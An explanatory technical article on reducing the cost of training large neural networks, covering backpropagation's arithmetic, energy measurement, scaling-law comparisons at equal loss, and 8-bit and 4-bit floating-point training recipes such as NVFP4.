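# Cheaper ways to train deep networks than dense backpropagation, and whether they work at the largest scale

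## What backpropagation costs and how a saving is measured

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them until the output is good, and backpropagation is the algorithm that computes, for all the weights at once, which way to move each one. It runs the network forward on some data, measures the error, and passes error signals backward layer by layer. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised it in 1986, and nearly every large network since then, including language models, has been trained with it. In the plain form of this method, called dense training, every weight takes part in the computation for every input.

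Pretraining one frontier model takes tens to hundreds of yottaflops, or at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). Researchers have proposed many ways to make training cheaper. Some store the numbers in fewer bits, some set most weights to zero and skip them, some run only part of the network for each input, and some replace the backward half of backpropagation with another learning rule. A few of these, such as 8-bit arithmetic, are already in wide use. It is still unclear whether the rest reach the same accuracy at frontier scale, with hundreds of billions of parameters or more and trillions of words of text, and whether the arithmetic they avoid saves time or electricity in practice.

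### Loss, gradient and update

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5%.

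The gradient has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. An update moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and then the cycle repeats on new text. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 2.6 billion parameters this way. The largest was trained on 52 billion tokens in batches of 65,536 tokens, which took roughly 800,000 updates.

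A simple way to estimate a gradient is to nudge one weight, rerun the network, see how the loss changes, and repeat for every other weight. For the 2.6-billion-parameter model, that would take 2.6 billion forward passes per update. Backpropagation computes the same gradient with about as much computation as three forward passes, for a reason that can be seen in a single layer.

### Three multiplications in one linear layer

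Most of the arithmetic in a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, is matrix multiplication. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, put the share at 99.8% for an encoder layer. Multiplying an M×K matrix by a K×N matrix takes 2MNK operations, because each combination of row, column and inner index needs one multiplication and one addition.

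A toy linear layer with three inputs and two outputs has six weights, which form a 3×2 matrix W. Four input tokens form a 4×3 matrix X.

The forward pass computes the outputs Y = XW. That is a 4×3 matrix times a 3×2 matrix, or 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 48 operations. NVIDIA's engineers call this product Fprop. The later layers then turn Y into predictions, the loss comes out at the end, and the backward pass works its way down again. It reaches the toy layer with a 4×2 matrix G, which holds the rate at which the loss changes with each entry of Y. Two products remain:

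- Dgrad multiplies G by the transpose of W (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped). The result is a 4×3 matrix, the gradient with respect to the layer's inputs, which the layer below needs in order to do its own backward step. Cost: 48 operations.
- Wgrad multiplies the transpose of X by G. The result is a 3×2 matrix with one entry for each weight, which is the thing the update uses. Cost: 48 operations.

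The total is 144 operations for six weights and four tokens, or six operations per weight per token. The ratio does not depend on the size of the layer, which is why scaling studies estimate the cost of a whole training run as C = 6ND, with N parameters and D tokens. (Between linear layers sit simple elementwise functions, and the update itself costs a few operations per weight. Both are tiny beside 65,536 tokens' worth of matrix products.)

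So computing a full gradient takes about three times as many operations as a forward pass, whatever the network's size. A learning rule with no backward pass, one forward pass per step and the same number of steps would therefore cut operations by at most two thirds. Montanari, Bullo and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization*, attribute the enormous amount of computation in deep learning to backpropagation's repeated forward and backward passes and to synchronized updates across many parameters. The operation count supports only part of this explanation, because removing the backward pass would eliminate two thirds of the work but leave the forward pass and the number of tokens unchanged.

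### Why the forward pass has to be remembered

Computing Wgrad requires X, the layer's input. The forward pass computes the bottom layers' inputs first, but the backward pass uses them last, so the machine must keep every layer's input in memory until the backward pass reaches that layer. These stored values are called activations.

The layer inputs stored for the backward pass can take up much more memory than the weights. In the largest model of Ferbach and colleagues, each of the 30 transformer blocks feeds its linear layers a total of 17,920 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, a batch of 65,536 tokens fills about 70 GB, while the weights fill about 5 GB at the same precision.

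Activation checkpointing reduces this memory by doing extra arithmetic. The machine keeps only some activations, such as the input to every fifth block, and discards the rest. When the backward pass reaches a group of five blocks, the machine reruns the forward pass through that group from the saved input, uses the recomputed activations, and discards them again. For the 30-block model, this would reduce the 70 GB to roughly 14 GB. It adds at most one forward pass, which raises the total from three units of work to four.

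### Operations, time and energy

A method can halve the number of operations and save no time, because training time also depends on how close the hardware gets to its peak speed. Hardware usually runs well below that peak. Training Ferbach and colleagues' largest model took about 7.4 × 10²⁰ operations and 626 hours on an NVIDIA H100, an average speed of about a third of the chip's peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Pedersen and colleagues found that training jobs on a collection of NVIDIA's internal clusters averaged about 20% of peak over two weeks, below the 35–50% they consider healthy.

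The gap often has mundane causes. On one 256-GPU robotics run, someone had left a debugging option on, so the processors exchanged checking messages during every communication step while the GPUs' arithmetic units sat idle. Turning it off raised efficiency 2.5-fold without changing any operation in the model. Even a clean matrix multiplication has some overhead, because the hardware works in fixed-size tiles and pads whatever does not fit. The padding adds 2–3% on average for well-aligned matrices of 4,096 rows or more, and can exceed 50% for very small ones.

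Lower-precision number formats also speed up training less than their specifications suggest. Pedersen and colleagues timed large, isolated matrix products in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic and found them 1.78, 3.27 and 6.10 times as fast as the baseline format, compared with specified speedups of 2, 4 and 8. On a real pretraining run across 6,144 GPUs, the team several times had to switch from a mix of the three formats to 16-bit only while debugging. The arithmetic completed per GPU per second stayed roughly constant, so something other than the matrix units was presumably limiting speed. This was observed only while debugging one run, so it does not settle how much low precision can speed up training, but it is a good reason to ask for wall-clock times.

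Energy, the third quantity, is power added up over time. A chip that draws 500 W for two hours uses one kilowatt-hour whether or not it computes anything useful. Moving data between chips and memories also takes energy, and chips use energy while they wait for that data.

Ahmed, Abdulah and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Energy Analysis of Multimodal Training on Grace Hopper Superchips*, measured this on models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters that learn from video and text. They kept the number of training samples fixed so that the total arithmetic would stay the same, and changed only where the activations were stored. Moving activations to the CPU's memory while the GPU kept computing cut energy by 4.7%, 10.9% and 13.2%, respectively. The largest model's run also took 10.5% less time, with the GPU's power draw nearly unchanged at a little over 420 W. But splitting each sequence across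 four GPUs instead of two slightly raised the 7-billion-parameter model's total energy, which the researchers attribute to communication between the chips.

Idle hardware also draws power. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) logged 756 GPUs in an academic cluster every second for 31 days. It counted a GPU as idle when a program was loaded on it but did almost nothing for at least five seconds. One L40S card drew about 110 W in that state and about 35 W with no program loaded. Training jobs spent 13% of their running time and 6% of their energy in that state. For models that wait for users' requests, the share of energy reached 48%.

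Training also uses energy outside the GPUs that do the arithmetic. *Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures* (2026) reports on a server answering requests with GPT-OSS-120B on two of its eight GPUs. It used 0.81 watt-hours per thousand tokens, including cooling and power delivery. The two busy GPUs accounted for 0.18 of that, the idle GPUs for 0.08, the CPU for 0.09, other components for 0.23, and the building's cooling and power delivery for the rest. A training cluster keeps more of its GPUs busy, so their share should be larger. Even so, a method that reduces the energy used for arithmetic without shortening the run reduces only part of the total. If it also shortens the run, the other energy use falls too.

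Few measured energy totals exist for whole training runs, and they differ in what they count. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, recorded GPU power at sub-second intervals while building Olmo 3, an open language model. They multiplied it by 1.74 to account for the rest of the servers and by 1.2 for cooling and power delivery. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter version took about 1.05 million GPU-hours and an estimated 1,423 MWh. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), from a Swiss team, estimates roughly 5 GWh for pretraining the team's earlier model family from scratch and 1.1 GWh for the continued pretraining that produced the new one. It calculates both figures by multiplying GPU-hours by an assumed 560 W per chip module, and it excludes idle time.

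Extrapolation is the only way to estimate the energy a frontier training run uses. At the H100 speed in the Ferbach experiments and the energy per GPU-hour in Morrison's, 10²⁶ operations would take about 115 GWh. Newer chips and 8-bit arithmetic should reduce that considerably, so the estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

### Comparing two methods at equal loss

Suppose a compute-saving method reaches a loss of 2.03 where the ordinary one reaches 2.00. The 1.5% gap looks like noise, but an equal-loss comparison can show how much compute it represents. Both methods are trained until they reach the same loss, and the compute they used is compared. Ferbach and colleagues call the ratio of the old method's compute to the new method's the compute multiplier. If the old method needs 1.4 units of compute to reach a target loss and the new one needs 1.0, the multiplier is 1.4. They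 describe this as a 40% saving, which is relative to the new method's compute. Relative to the old method's compute, the saving is 29%.

Running both methods to the same loss at full scale is rarely affordable, so the usual substitute is a scaling law, a formula fitted to many smaller runs that links compute to loss. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls as a power of compute:

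L = k · C^(−f), with f about 0.05.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the law mattered because it held over many orders of magnitude, so researchers could use small runs to predict the results of expensive ones. Because the exponent is tiny, large multiplicative increases in compute "produce only modest additive reductions in loss" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Cutting the loss by 10% takes about eight times the compute, and halving it would take a million times the compute.

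Small losses of quality are therefore expensive to buy back. Say that at equal compute the cheaper method's loss is higher by a fraction g, and that its curve has the same shape as the baseline's, only shifted up. To get down to the baseline's loss it needs compute C′ such that

(1 + g) · k · C′^(−f) = k · C^(−f), which gives C′/C = (1 + g)^(1/f).

With f = 0.05 the power is 20. A gap of 0.4% corresponds to 1.004²⁰ = 1.08, or 8% more compute, and a gap of 1.5% corresponds to 1.015²⁰ = 1.35, or 35% more. A gap of 1.5% is realistic, since NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model trained in a 4-bit format finished with a gap slightly above that against an 8-bit baseline. If a method halves the compute per token but leaves a 1.5% gap, its net saving is a factor of 2 / 1.35 = 1.48. A gap of 3.5% cancels the saving entirely.

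The simple power law leaves something out, however. No model can predict text perfectly, because text is partly unpredictable, so the loss has a floor E that no amount of compute removes:

L = E + k · C^(−f).

More compute reduces only the part of the loss above the floor, so closing a loss gap multiplies the compute needed by (1 + g·L/(L − E))^(1/f), where g is the gap as a fraction of the loss L, E is the floor and f is the exponent. The 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, known as Chinchilla after the model it produced, fitted a floor of 1.69 and an exponent of 0.154. That exponent is about three times Kaplan's, but the two laws give almost the same multiplier at a loss of 2.5. Their estimates diverge as the loss approaches the floor.

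| Scaling law | Extra compute for a 0.4% gap | Extra compute for a 1.5% gap |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan 2020, no floor, f = 0.050 | 8% | 35% |
| Chinchilla 2022, floor 1.69, f = 0.154, at loss 2.5 | 8% | 34% |
| Same law, at loss 2.0 | 18% | 82% |
| Same law, at loss 1.9 | 26% | 129% |
| Ferbach and colleagues, no floor, f = 0.048 | 9% | 36% |
| Ferbach and colleagues, floor 1.05, f = 0.074, at loss 2.5 | 10% | 41% |
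| Ferbach and colleagues, large-scale end only, f = 0.03 | 14% | 64% |

Under the Chinchilla scaling law, at a loss of 2.0, a method that uses half the compute per token but has a 1.5% higher loss has an overall compute advantage of about 10%. A fixed percentage gap in loss takes more compute to close as the baseline model improves, so such methods lose more of their advantage at the largest scale, where savings would matter most.

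The last three rows come from one set of 2026 experiments on one kind of model, and they show how much the answer depends on the curve fitted. Ferbach and colleagues found that a single power law did not describe their data well, but the sum of two did. The steeper one dominates small runs, and the slower one, with an exponent of about 0.03, dominates large runs. If that holds beyond their 2.6 billion parameters, the usual exponent of 0.05 averages over two regimes and understates the compute needed to close a gap in loss at the largest scale. Their largest run is still far smaller than frontier runs.

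Other work points to the same fragility. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving out the floor when fitting the Pythia series of language models changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two. Extrapolation makes the problem worse. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the estimated efficiency gain of transformers over LSTMs, an older architecture, ranges from 17-fold to 2.16-million-fold depending on the assumed difference between their exponents. Careful fits can still predict well. OpenAI used a law with a floor to forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

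Every row of the table also assumes that the cheaper method's curve runs parallel to the baseline's. Ferbach and colleagues found this for optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into updates. The five they compared had nearly identical exponents at the large end, and their advantages looked like a fixed shift. The assumption may not hold for methods that use fewer bits or leave out weights. If the gap widens as models grow, a penalty estimated on a small model is too low, and only larger runs can show this.

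### What happens to the saving

Cheaper training could reduce the electricity that training uses, or developers could spend the saving on larger models. This is hard to test directly because nobody can observe the models a company would have built at the old price, but the incentives favor larger models. Under Kaplan's law, doubling compute lowers the loss by about 3.4%, and developers have kept paying for improvements of that size. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, NVIDIA lists lower energy consumption among the reasons for narrower number formats, and it also calls efficient pretraining essential for "the next generation of even more capable LLMs".

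The Olmo project is consistent with that reading but doesn't prove it. Morrison and colleagues estimate that developing Olmo 3 emitted about 4,251 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, roughly eight times their figure for an earlier series of models of up to 13 billion parameters. They attribute the increase to larger models and a much more complicated pipeline. Experiments, failed runs and tuning took 82% of the GPU-hours, up from about half for the earlier series. A method that halved the GPU-hours of only the final training runs would have saved about 9% of the project's total.

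## How training works with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers

Backpropagation can use shorter numbers without changing the algorithm. A linear layer still needs three matrix products with the same number of operations, but each operation takes less energy and a chip completes more of them per second. Shorter numbers also increase rounding error, and an error too small to notice in one update can add up over a long run. NVIDIA's longest published 4-bit run, on 10 trillion tokens, made about 1.7 million updates.

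### Sign, exponent and mantissa

A floating-point number is a binary form of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, a group of bits holds an exponent, and the remaining bits, the mantissa, hold the digits after a leading 1. The value is ±1.mantissa × 2^exponent. More exponent bits widen the range of magnitudes a format can hold, and more mantissa bits space the numbers in that range more closely. E4M3 is a format with one sign bit, four exponent bits and three mantissa bits.

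FP32, the traditional 32-bit format, is E8M23, meaning it has 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. BF16 is E8M7, so it covers the same range as FP32 but rounds every number to within about 0.4%. FP8 has two versions: E4M3, whose largest value is 448, and E5M2, which has a wider range but one fewer mantissa bit. FP4 is E2M1.

### Why shorter numbers cost less

To multiply two floating-point numbers, a chip adds the exponents, multiplies the mantissas, then shifts and rounds the result. *Hardware Efficient Quantization for Green Custom Foundation Models* reports that the mantissa multiplier is the largest part of this hardware. The multiplier must be one bit wider than the stored mantissa because the leading 1 is used in the multiplication but not stored, and its size grows roughly with the square of its width. BF16 needs an 8 × 8-bit multiplier, which combines 64 pairs of bits, while FP4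 needs a 2 × 2-bit multiplier, which combines four.

Energy falls more slowly than this, because the multiplier is only part of the circuit. Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *TransDot*, designed an arithmetic unit that can switch between formats and estimated its energy use from the finished chip layout:

| Format | Exponent and mantissa bits | Mantissa multiplier | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
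| FP32 | 8 + 23 | 24 × 24 bits | 3.75 pJ |
| FP16 | 5 + 10 | 11 × 11 bits | 1.80 pJ |
| FP8 | 4 + 3 | 4 × 4 bits | 0.84 pJ |
| FP4 | 2 + 1 | 2 × 2 bits | 0.41 pJ |

These figures imply that the unit draws about 7 milliwatts in every mode and completes twice as many operations per cycle each time the number of bits per value halves. In the low-precision modes it still adds the products in FP32, because a matrix product sums thousands of terms and a running total with fewer bits would lose the small ones.

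However, arithmetic uses little of a chip's energy. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) attributes only a tiny fraction of energy use to the floating-point unit and most of it to moving data through caches, registers and interconnects. *Adaptive Block-Scaled Data Types* (2026) makes the same point about training in particular. Shorter numbers also save energy here, because the chip moves fewer bits. In *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the arithmetic in FP8, because their GPUs cannot multiply 4-bit numbers, and used FP4 only to store activations and send them between chips. This cut the traffic from 1.03 to 0.53 bytes per number, and a 671-billion-parameter model trained 12.5% faster.

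### Eight magnitudes and a shared scale

With two exponent bits and one mantissa bit, FP4 can represent eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with either sign. The steps between them are 0.5 up to 2, 1 from 2 to 4, and 2 from 4 to 6.

The values in a network do not fit this grid, so software first divides them by a scale. One scale for a whole matrix is not enough because the largest FP4 magnitude is only 12 times the smallest nonzero one. The 4-bit formats therefore use a separate scale for each small block of neighbouring values. In NVFP4, sixteen values share one 8-bit E4M3 scale, which maps the largest of them to 6.

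If the largest value in a block is 0.9, the scale is 0.9 / 6 = 0.15. Dividing by the scale turns 0.9 into 6 and 0.2 into 1.33. The nearest FP4 magnitude to 1.33 is 1.5, and multiplying that by the scale gives 0.225 instead of 0.2, an error of 12.5%. Any value below 0.0375, or 1/24 of the largest value, rounds to zero.

Each block's scale also has to fit into 8 bits. NVFP4 adds one FP32 scale for the entire matrix, which moves the largest block scale to 448, the maximum in E4M3. The other block scales round to the nearest E4M3 number. Rounding the scales does little harm. In *Four Over Six*, Cook, Guo and colleagues (2025) converted the trained language model Llama-3.1-8B to NVFP4 and found that all the loss of quality came from rounding the values, not the scales.

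MXFP4, an earlier industry standard, is coarser. Each block has 32 values, and its scale must be a power of two. The scale for the block above rounds up from 0.15 to 0.25. Divided by this scale, the largest value becomes 3.6, which rounds to 4 and decodes to 1.0, while 0.2 becomes 0.8, which rounds to 1 and decodes to 0.25. No value in the block uses the magnitude 6. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* notes that in the worst case a block can use neither 4 nor 6, which halves the ratio between its largest and smallest nonzero magnitudes.

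### Why gradients are harder to shorten than weights

Rounding to the nearest value gives the smallest error for each number, but it always rounds the same number in the same direction. Stochastic rounding picks one of the two neighbouring values at random, with probabilities that depend on how close each one is. The scaled value 1.33 is two thirds of the way from 1 to 1.5, so it becomes 1.5 two thirds of the time and 1 otherwise. These decode to 0.225 and 0.15, so the decoded result averages 0.2, the original value. A rounding rule is unbiased if its average result equals the original number.

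Individual results tend to be less accurate, though. Rounding 0.2 to the nearest value always gives an error of 0.025, while stochastic rounding sometimes gives 0.05. *Quartet II* (Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues, 2026) found that stochastic rounding has about 2.6 times the mean squared error of nearest rounding on normally distributed numbers in NVFP4.

For weights, a small rounding error matters more than a correct average, because training computes the loss with the rounded weights and can settle on weights that work well after rounding. Training can't adapt to gradient rounding in this way. A matrix product adds up error signals from many tokens, and the optimizer adds up many updates, so the average needs to be correct. Anything that rounding removes every time never reaches the weights.

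Suppose the block above holds error signals, one of which is 0.03. Scaling makes it 0.2, which nearest rounding turns into zero. If the same signal recurs in 10,000 updates, the total should be 300, but nearest rounding gives 0. Stochastic rounding gives 0.075 in 40% of cases and zero in the rest, so the total is 300, give or take about 4. The total error grows in proportion to the number of updates when every rounding error is the same, but only with the square root of that number when the errors are random and average to zero.

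Outliers make this worse. If one value in the block were 9 instead of 0.9, the scale would be 1.5, and rounding to the nearest value would turn everything below 0.375 into zero, including the 0.2 that stayed nonzero before. Larger models appear to have more outliers, and NVIDIA gives this as the reason some remedies matter on large models but make no difference on small ones.

Experiments support rounding gradients differently from weights and activations. When NVIDIA's researchers trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model, training was stable with stochastic rounding of the error signals but diverged with stochastic rounding of the activations or the weights. Their recipe therefore rounds weights and activations to the nearest value and only the error signals stochastically.

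### Random Hadamard transforms

Every entry in a Hadamard matrix is +1 or −1, divided by a constant so that multiplying a list of numbers by the matrix preserves the sum of their squares. For four numbers the constant is 2. The block 8, 0, 0, 0 becomes 4, 4, 4, 4, which spreads the outlier over all four positions and halves the largest value. On longer blocks of real data the results roughly follow a bell curve, which suits a scale shared by the whole block.

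The transform needs no separate step to undo it. If H is the Hadamard matrix, then H times its own transpose is the identity matrix, so transforming both inputs of a product leaves the result unchanged:

(A H)(Hᵀ B) = A B.

The two sides differ only by the rounding that happens between the transform and the multiplication.

The same matrix also turns 4, 4, 4, 4 into 8, 0, 0, 0, so it can create an outlier in data that had none. Flipping some signs at random beforehand makes that unlikely. For example, flipping the first sign gives −4, 4, 4, 4, which the matrix turns into 4, −4, −4, −4.

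NVIDIA's recipe applies 16 × 16 transforms to the two inputs of Wgrad, the product that gives the weight gradients, but not to the inputs of the other two products. Transforming those as well made the loss worse on the 1.2-billion-parameter model, perhaps because the transform adds rounding error. Matrix size and random signs made no visible difference on that model, but on a 12-billion-parameter model, using 4 × 4 matrices raised the loss, and so did leaving out the random signs. Tests on only the smaller model would therefore not have shown that these ways of reducing computation raise the loss on a larger one.

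### Two-dimensional weight scaling

Blackwell, NVIDIA's chip generation with 4-bit arithmetic, requires each block of sixteen values to lie along the dimension that the matrix product sums over. The forward pass and Dgrad, the product that passes error signals to the layer below, sum over different dimensions of the weight matrix, so the weights must be grouped into different blocks for the two products.

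That gives one weight two values. For example, a weight of 0.2 rounds to 0.225 if the largest value in its forward block is 0.9. If the largest value in its backward block is 0.6, the scale is 0.1 and the weight stays at 0.2. The backward pass then computes the gradient of a slightly different network from the one that produced the loss. NVIDIA solves this by using one scale for each 16 × 16 tile of weights, so that each weight rounds to the same value in both passes.

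This makes rounding less precise, because 256 weights now share a scale instead of 16. Panferov and colleagues found that it raises the mean squared error of nearest rounding by about 38% on normally distributed numbers. They went back to blocks of 16 and accepted some mismatch between the forward and backward weights. To limit the mismatch, they produced the backward weights by rounding the forward weights a second time instead of rounding the originals. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training*, tested this on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and found that it lowered the training loss.

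### MS-EDEN

Stochastic rounding makes a random choice for each value, and sixteen of these per block add a lot of noise. Panferov and colleagues introduced MS-EDEN, which randomizes the scale instead of the values. It adapts EDEN, a method for compressing the messages that computers exchange when they train a model together.

The procedure first applies a random Hadamard transform to chunks of 128 values, then rounds the transformed values to the nearest FP4 number. Nearest rounding can make a block systematically too long or too short, so the next step computes a correction factor for each block,

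S = ⟨x, x⟩ / ⟨x, Q(x)⟩,

where x is the transformed block, Q(x) is its rounded version, and the angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. For the two values 0.9 and 0.2, which round to 0.9 and 0.225, S is 0.85 / 0.855, or 0.994. Multiplying the block's scale by S corrects the length. The remaining error points in a different direction for each random transform, so it averages out.

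An 8-bit scale cannot express a change of 0.6%, because neighbouring E4M3 numbers are at least 6% apart. MS-EDEN therefore rounds the corrected scale stochastically, so that it is right on average. The result has almost the accuracy of nearest rounding:

| Rounding method in NVFP4 | Values per scale | Mean squared error (× 10⁻³) | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 16 | 9.0 | no |
| Nearest, with Four Over Six | 16 | 7.6 | no |
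| Nearest | 256 | 12.4 | no |
| Nearest, with Four Over Six | 256 | 12.4 | no |
| Stochastic | 16 | 23.5 | yes |
| MS-EDEN | 16 | 9.4 | yes |

These are Panferov and colleagues' figures for normally distributed numbers. Real error signals have outliers, though the Hadamard transform makes their distribution closer to normal. The mathematical guarantee of unbiasedness is exact only for very long chunks, but the researchers report that chunks of 64 are long enough in practice.

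Agrusa and colleagues added the newer techniques to NVIDIA's recipe step by step. The largest improvement came when they replaced stochastic rounding with MS-EDEN on the error signals and used Four Over Six on the weights and activations of the backward pass. Also using MS-EDEN on those weights and activations brought no clear benefit, which fits the view that the harm from bias comes through the gradients.

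### Four Over Six

Four Over Six addresses the gap between 4 and 6 in the 4-bit grid. Cook and colleagues give the example of a block containing 10, 20, 30 and 40. Mapping 40 to 6 gives a scale of 6.67, which E4M3 stores as 6.5. Dividing 30 by 6.5 gives 4.62, which rounds down to 4 and decodes to 26. If 40 maps to 4 instead, the scale is 10 and all four values fit the grid exactly.

Other blocks are more accurate when their largest value maps to 6. The block 15, 30, 120, 180 fits exactly when 180 maps to 6 but has a large error when it maps to 4. The method rounds every block both ways and keeps the result closer to the original values, which adds less than 15% overhead to the rounding step. Mapping the largest value to 4 in every block was worse than mapping it to 6 in every block, probably because it narrows the range.

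MXFP4 cannot use Four Over Six, because mapping to 4 needs a scale 50% larger and MXFP4 scales change only by factors of two. The method also gains nothing on weights that share one scale across a 16 × 16 tile, as the table shows. Panferov and colleagues point out that it conflicts with stochastic rounding of gradients, because choosing the closer of two random results makes the rounding wrong on average. Cook and colleagues had used the two together, and found that applying Four Over Six to the activations alone worked about as well.

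### What stays in high precision

Training "in 4 bits" refers to the inputs of most matrix products. NVIDIA's recipe keeps much of the rest longer:

| Quantity | Format |
|---|---|
| Weights, activations and error signals entering most linear layers' products | NVFP4 |
| Results of those products | BF16 or FP32 |
| Linear layers in roughly the last 15% of the network | BF16 |
| Attention products, softmax, normalization, embeddings, output layer | BF16 or FP32 |
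| Master weights, accumulated weight gradients, optimizer state | FP32 |

The optimizer updates the master weights, which need many bits because the updates are small. In the block with scale 0.15, a weight of 0.2 rounds to 0.225 until it drops below 0.1875. If each update lowers the master weight by 0.0001, the FP4 value stays at 0.225 for 125 updates and then drops to 0.15. Without the more precise master copy, rounding would erase each update and the weight would never change. At each update, the software rounds the master weights to FP4, computes the gradient with the rounded copy, and applies that gradient to the master weights as if no rounding had taken place. Researchers call this shortcut the straight-through estimator. It is needed because the true derivative of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so it wouldn't show which way to change the weights.

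The final layers are a harder problem. NVIDIA's models diverged when every linear layer used NVFP4, and the weight gradients of the last layers had the largest rounding errors. Agrusa and colleagues tried again with MS-EDEN, Four Over Six and larger transforms, but their 8-billion-parameter model still diverged after about 300 billion tokens. A closely related recipe had worked without exempting the final layers in Panferov and colleagues' experiments, but those used models of at most 1.9 billion parameters and at most 38 billion tokens.

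Keeping some of the work in BF16 limits the speedup. NVIDIA's GB200 chips multiply NVFP4 matrices up to four times as fast as BF16 ones. If 15% of the work in linear layers stays in BF16, those layers run at most 1 / (0.15 + 0.85/4) = 2.8 times as fast as they would entirely in BF16, before counting the time spent on scales and transforms.

Hu, Luschi and Balanca (2026), in *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining*, tried to remove these extra steps by changing the scale format. Scales are never negative, so they turned E4M3's unused sign bit into a fifth exponent bit, which raises the largest scale from 448 to 61,440. Current chips do not support the format, so they emulated it in software. An 8-billion-parameter model trained stably on 189 billion tokens without Hadamard transforms and with all 112 internal linear layers in FP4. On real hardware, removing the transforms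 and the BF16 layers from ordinary NVFP4 made training 21% faster but caused repeated spikes in the loss. The new format looks promising, but the run ended well before the 300 billion tokens at which Agrusa and colleagues' model failed.

Attention and the optimizer are the other large exceptions, and *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) extends 4-bit numbers to both.

### Finished models and one-bit models

Developers often convert a model to 4 bits after training it in higher precision. This makes the model cheaper to use but doesn't reduce the cost of training. It is also an easier problem, because the weights no longer change, there are no gradients, and software can tune the scales on a small set of sample texts. *Replay the Curvature* (2026) converts models of up to 397 billion parameters to NVFP4 using 255 documents. Conversion usually reduces quality somewhat. In Cook and colleagues' tests, plain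 conversion to NVFP4 raised Llama-3.1-8B's per-word perplexity (the exponential of its loss) from 7.54 to 8.43, and Four Over Six lowered that to 8.30.

A model trained in NVFP4 may have adapted to rounding, but its master weights are still in FP32, so its developers can run it in any format. NVIDIA, for example, trained a 12-billion-parameter model with 4-bit numbers and measured its benchmark scores in BF16.

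BitNet, a series of language models from Microsoft Research, uses far fewer bits per weight. In the 2024 version, every weight in the linear layers is −1, 0 or +1 times a shared scale. Three possible values take log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. Multiplying a number by −1, 0 or +1 means subtracting it, skipping it or adding it, so suitable hardware could run the trained model with almost no multiplications.

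Training BitNet on today's GPUs takes about as much arithmetic as training an ordinary 16-bit model of the same size, because the gradients, the optimizer state and the optimizer's master copy of each weight all stay in high precision. The forward pass rounds each master weight to one of the three values, and the straight-through estimator carries the gradient back to the master copy. Matthieu Courbariaux, Yoshua Bengio and Jean-Pierre David used the same arrangement in 2015 for BinaryConnect, a method for training networks with two-valued weights.

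## How far low-precision training has been taken

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released in December 2024, established 8-bit training for very large models. It has 671 billion parameters and is a mixture of experts, in which a router picks a few sub-networks for each token, so each token uses only about 37 billion of them. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with NVIDIA's Hopper chips, which came one generation before Blackwell and can multiply FP8 numbers but not FP4 ones. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the first successful use of FP8 with block scales at that size.

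Training in FP8 needs much less care than training in FP4. The E4M3 format of FP8 covers magnitudes from 1/512 to 448, a ratio of about 230,000, compared with 12 for FP4. One scale is therefore enough for 128 activations or a 128 × 128 tile of weights, and DeepSeek's recipe needs neither Hadamard transforms nor stochastic rounding. In tests on smaller models before the main run, DeepSeek found a loss gap to BF16 of less than 0.25%. Under Kaplan's scaling law, closing a 0.25% gap would take about 5% more compute.

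FP8 has since become common. DeepSeek's model card for DeepSeek-V4 lists the precision of the base models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters, as mixed, mainly FP8. This describes the published weights, so it suggests but does not prove that the models were trained in 8-bit precision.

### A 12-billion-parameter model in 4 bits

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* provides the most direct evidence on 4-bit training over trillions of tokens. NVIDIA's researchers trained two copies of a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, one in NVFP4 and one in FP8 with a recipe close to DeepSeek's. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, stayed constant for the first 8 trillion tokens, then fell to a hundredth of that value over the last 2 trillion.

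The loss gap stayed below 1% while the learning rate was constant, then widened to slightly above 1.5% as the learning rate fell. NVIDIA found that switching to BF16 for this last phase reduces the gap, so a developer could run most of the training in 4 bits and finish in 16 bits.

The two copies scored about the same on benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | general knowledge | 77.36 | 76.57 |
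| MMLU-Pro | harder general knowledge | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| AGIEval English | exam questions | 67.01 | 70.31 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 89.08 | 92.27 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 83.32 | 81.48 |
| Global MMLU | knowledge in several languages | 74.00 | 74.94 |
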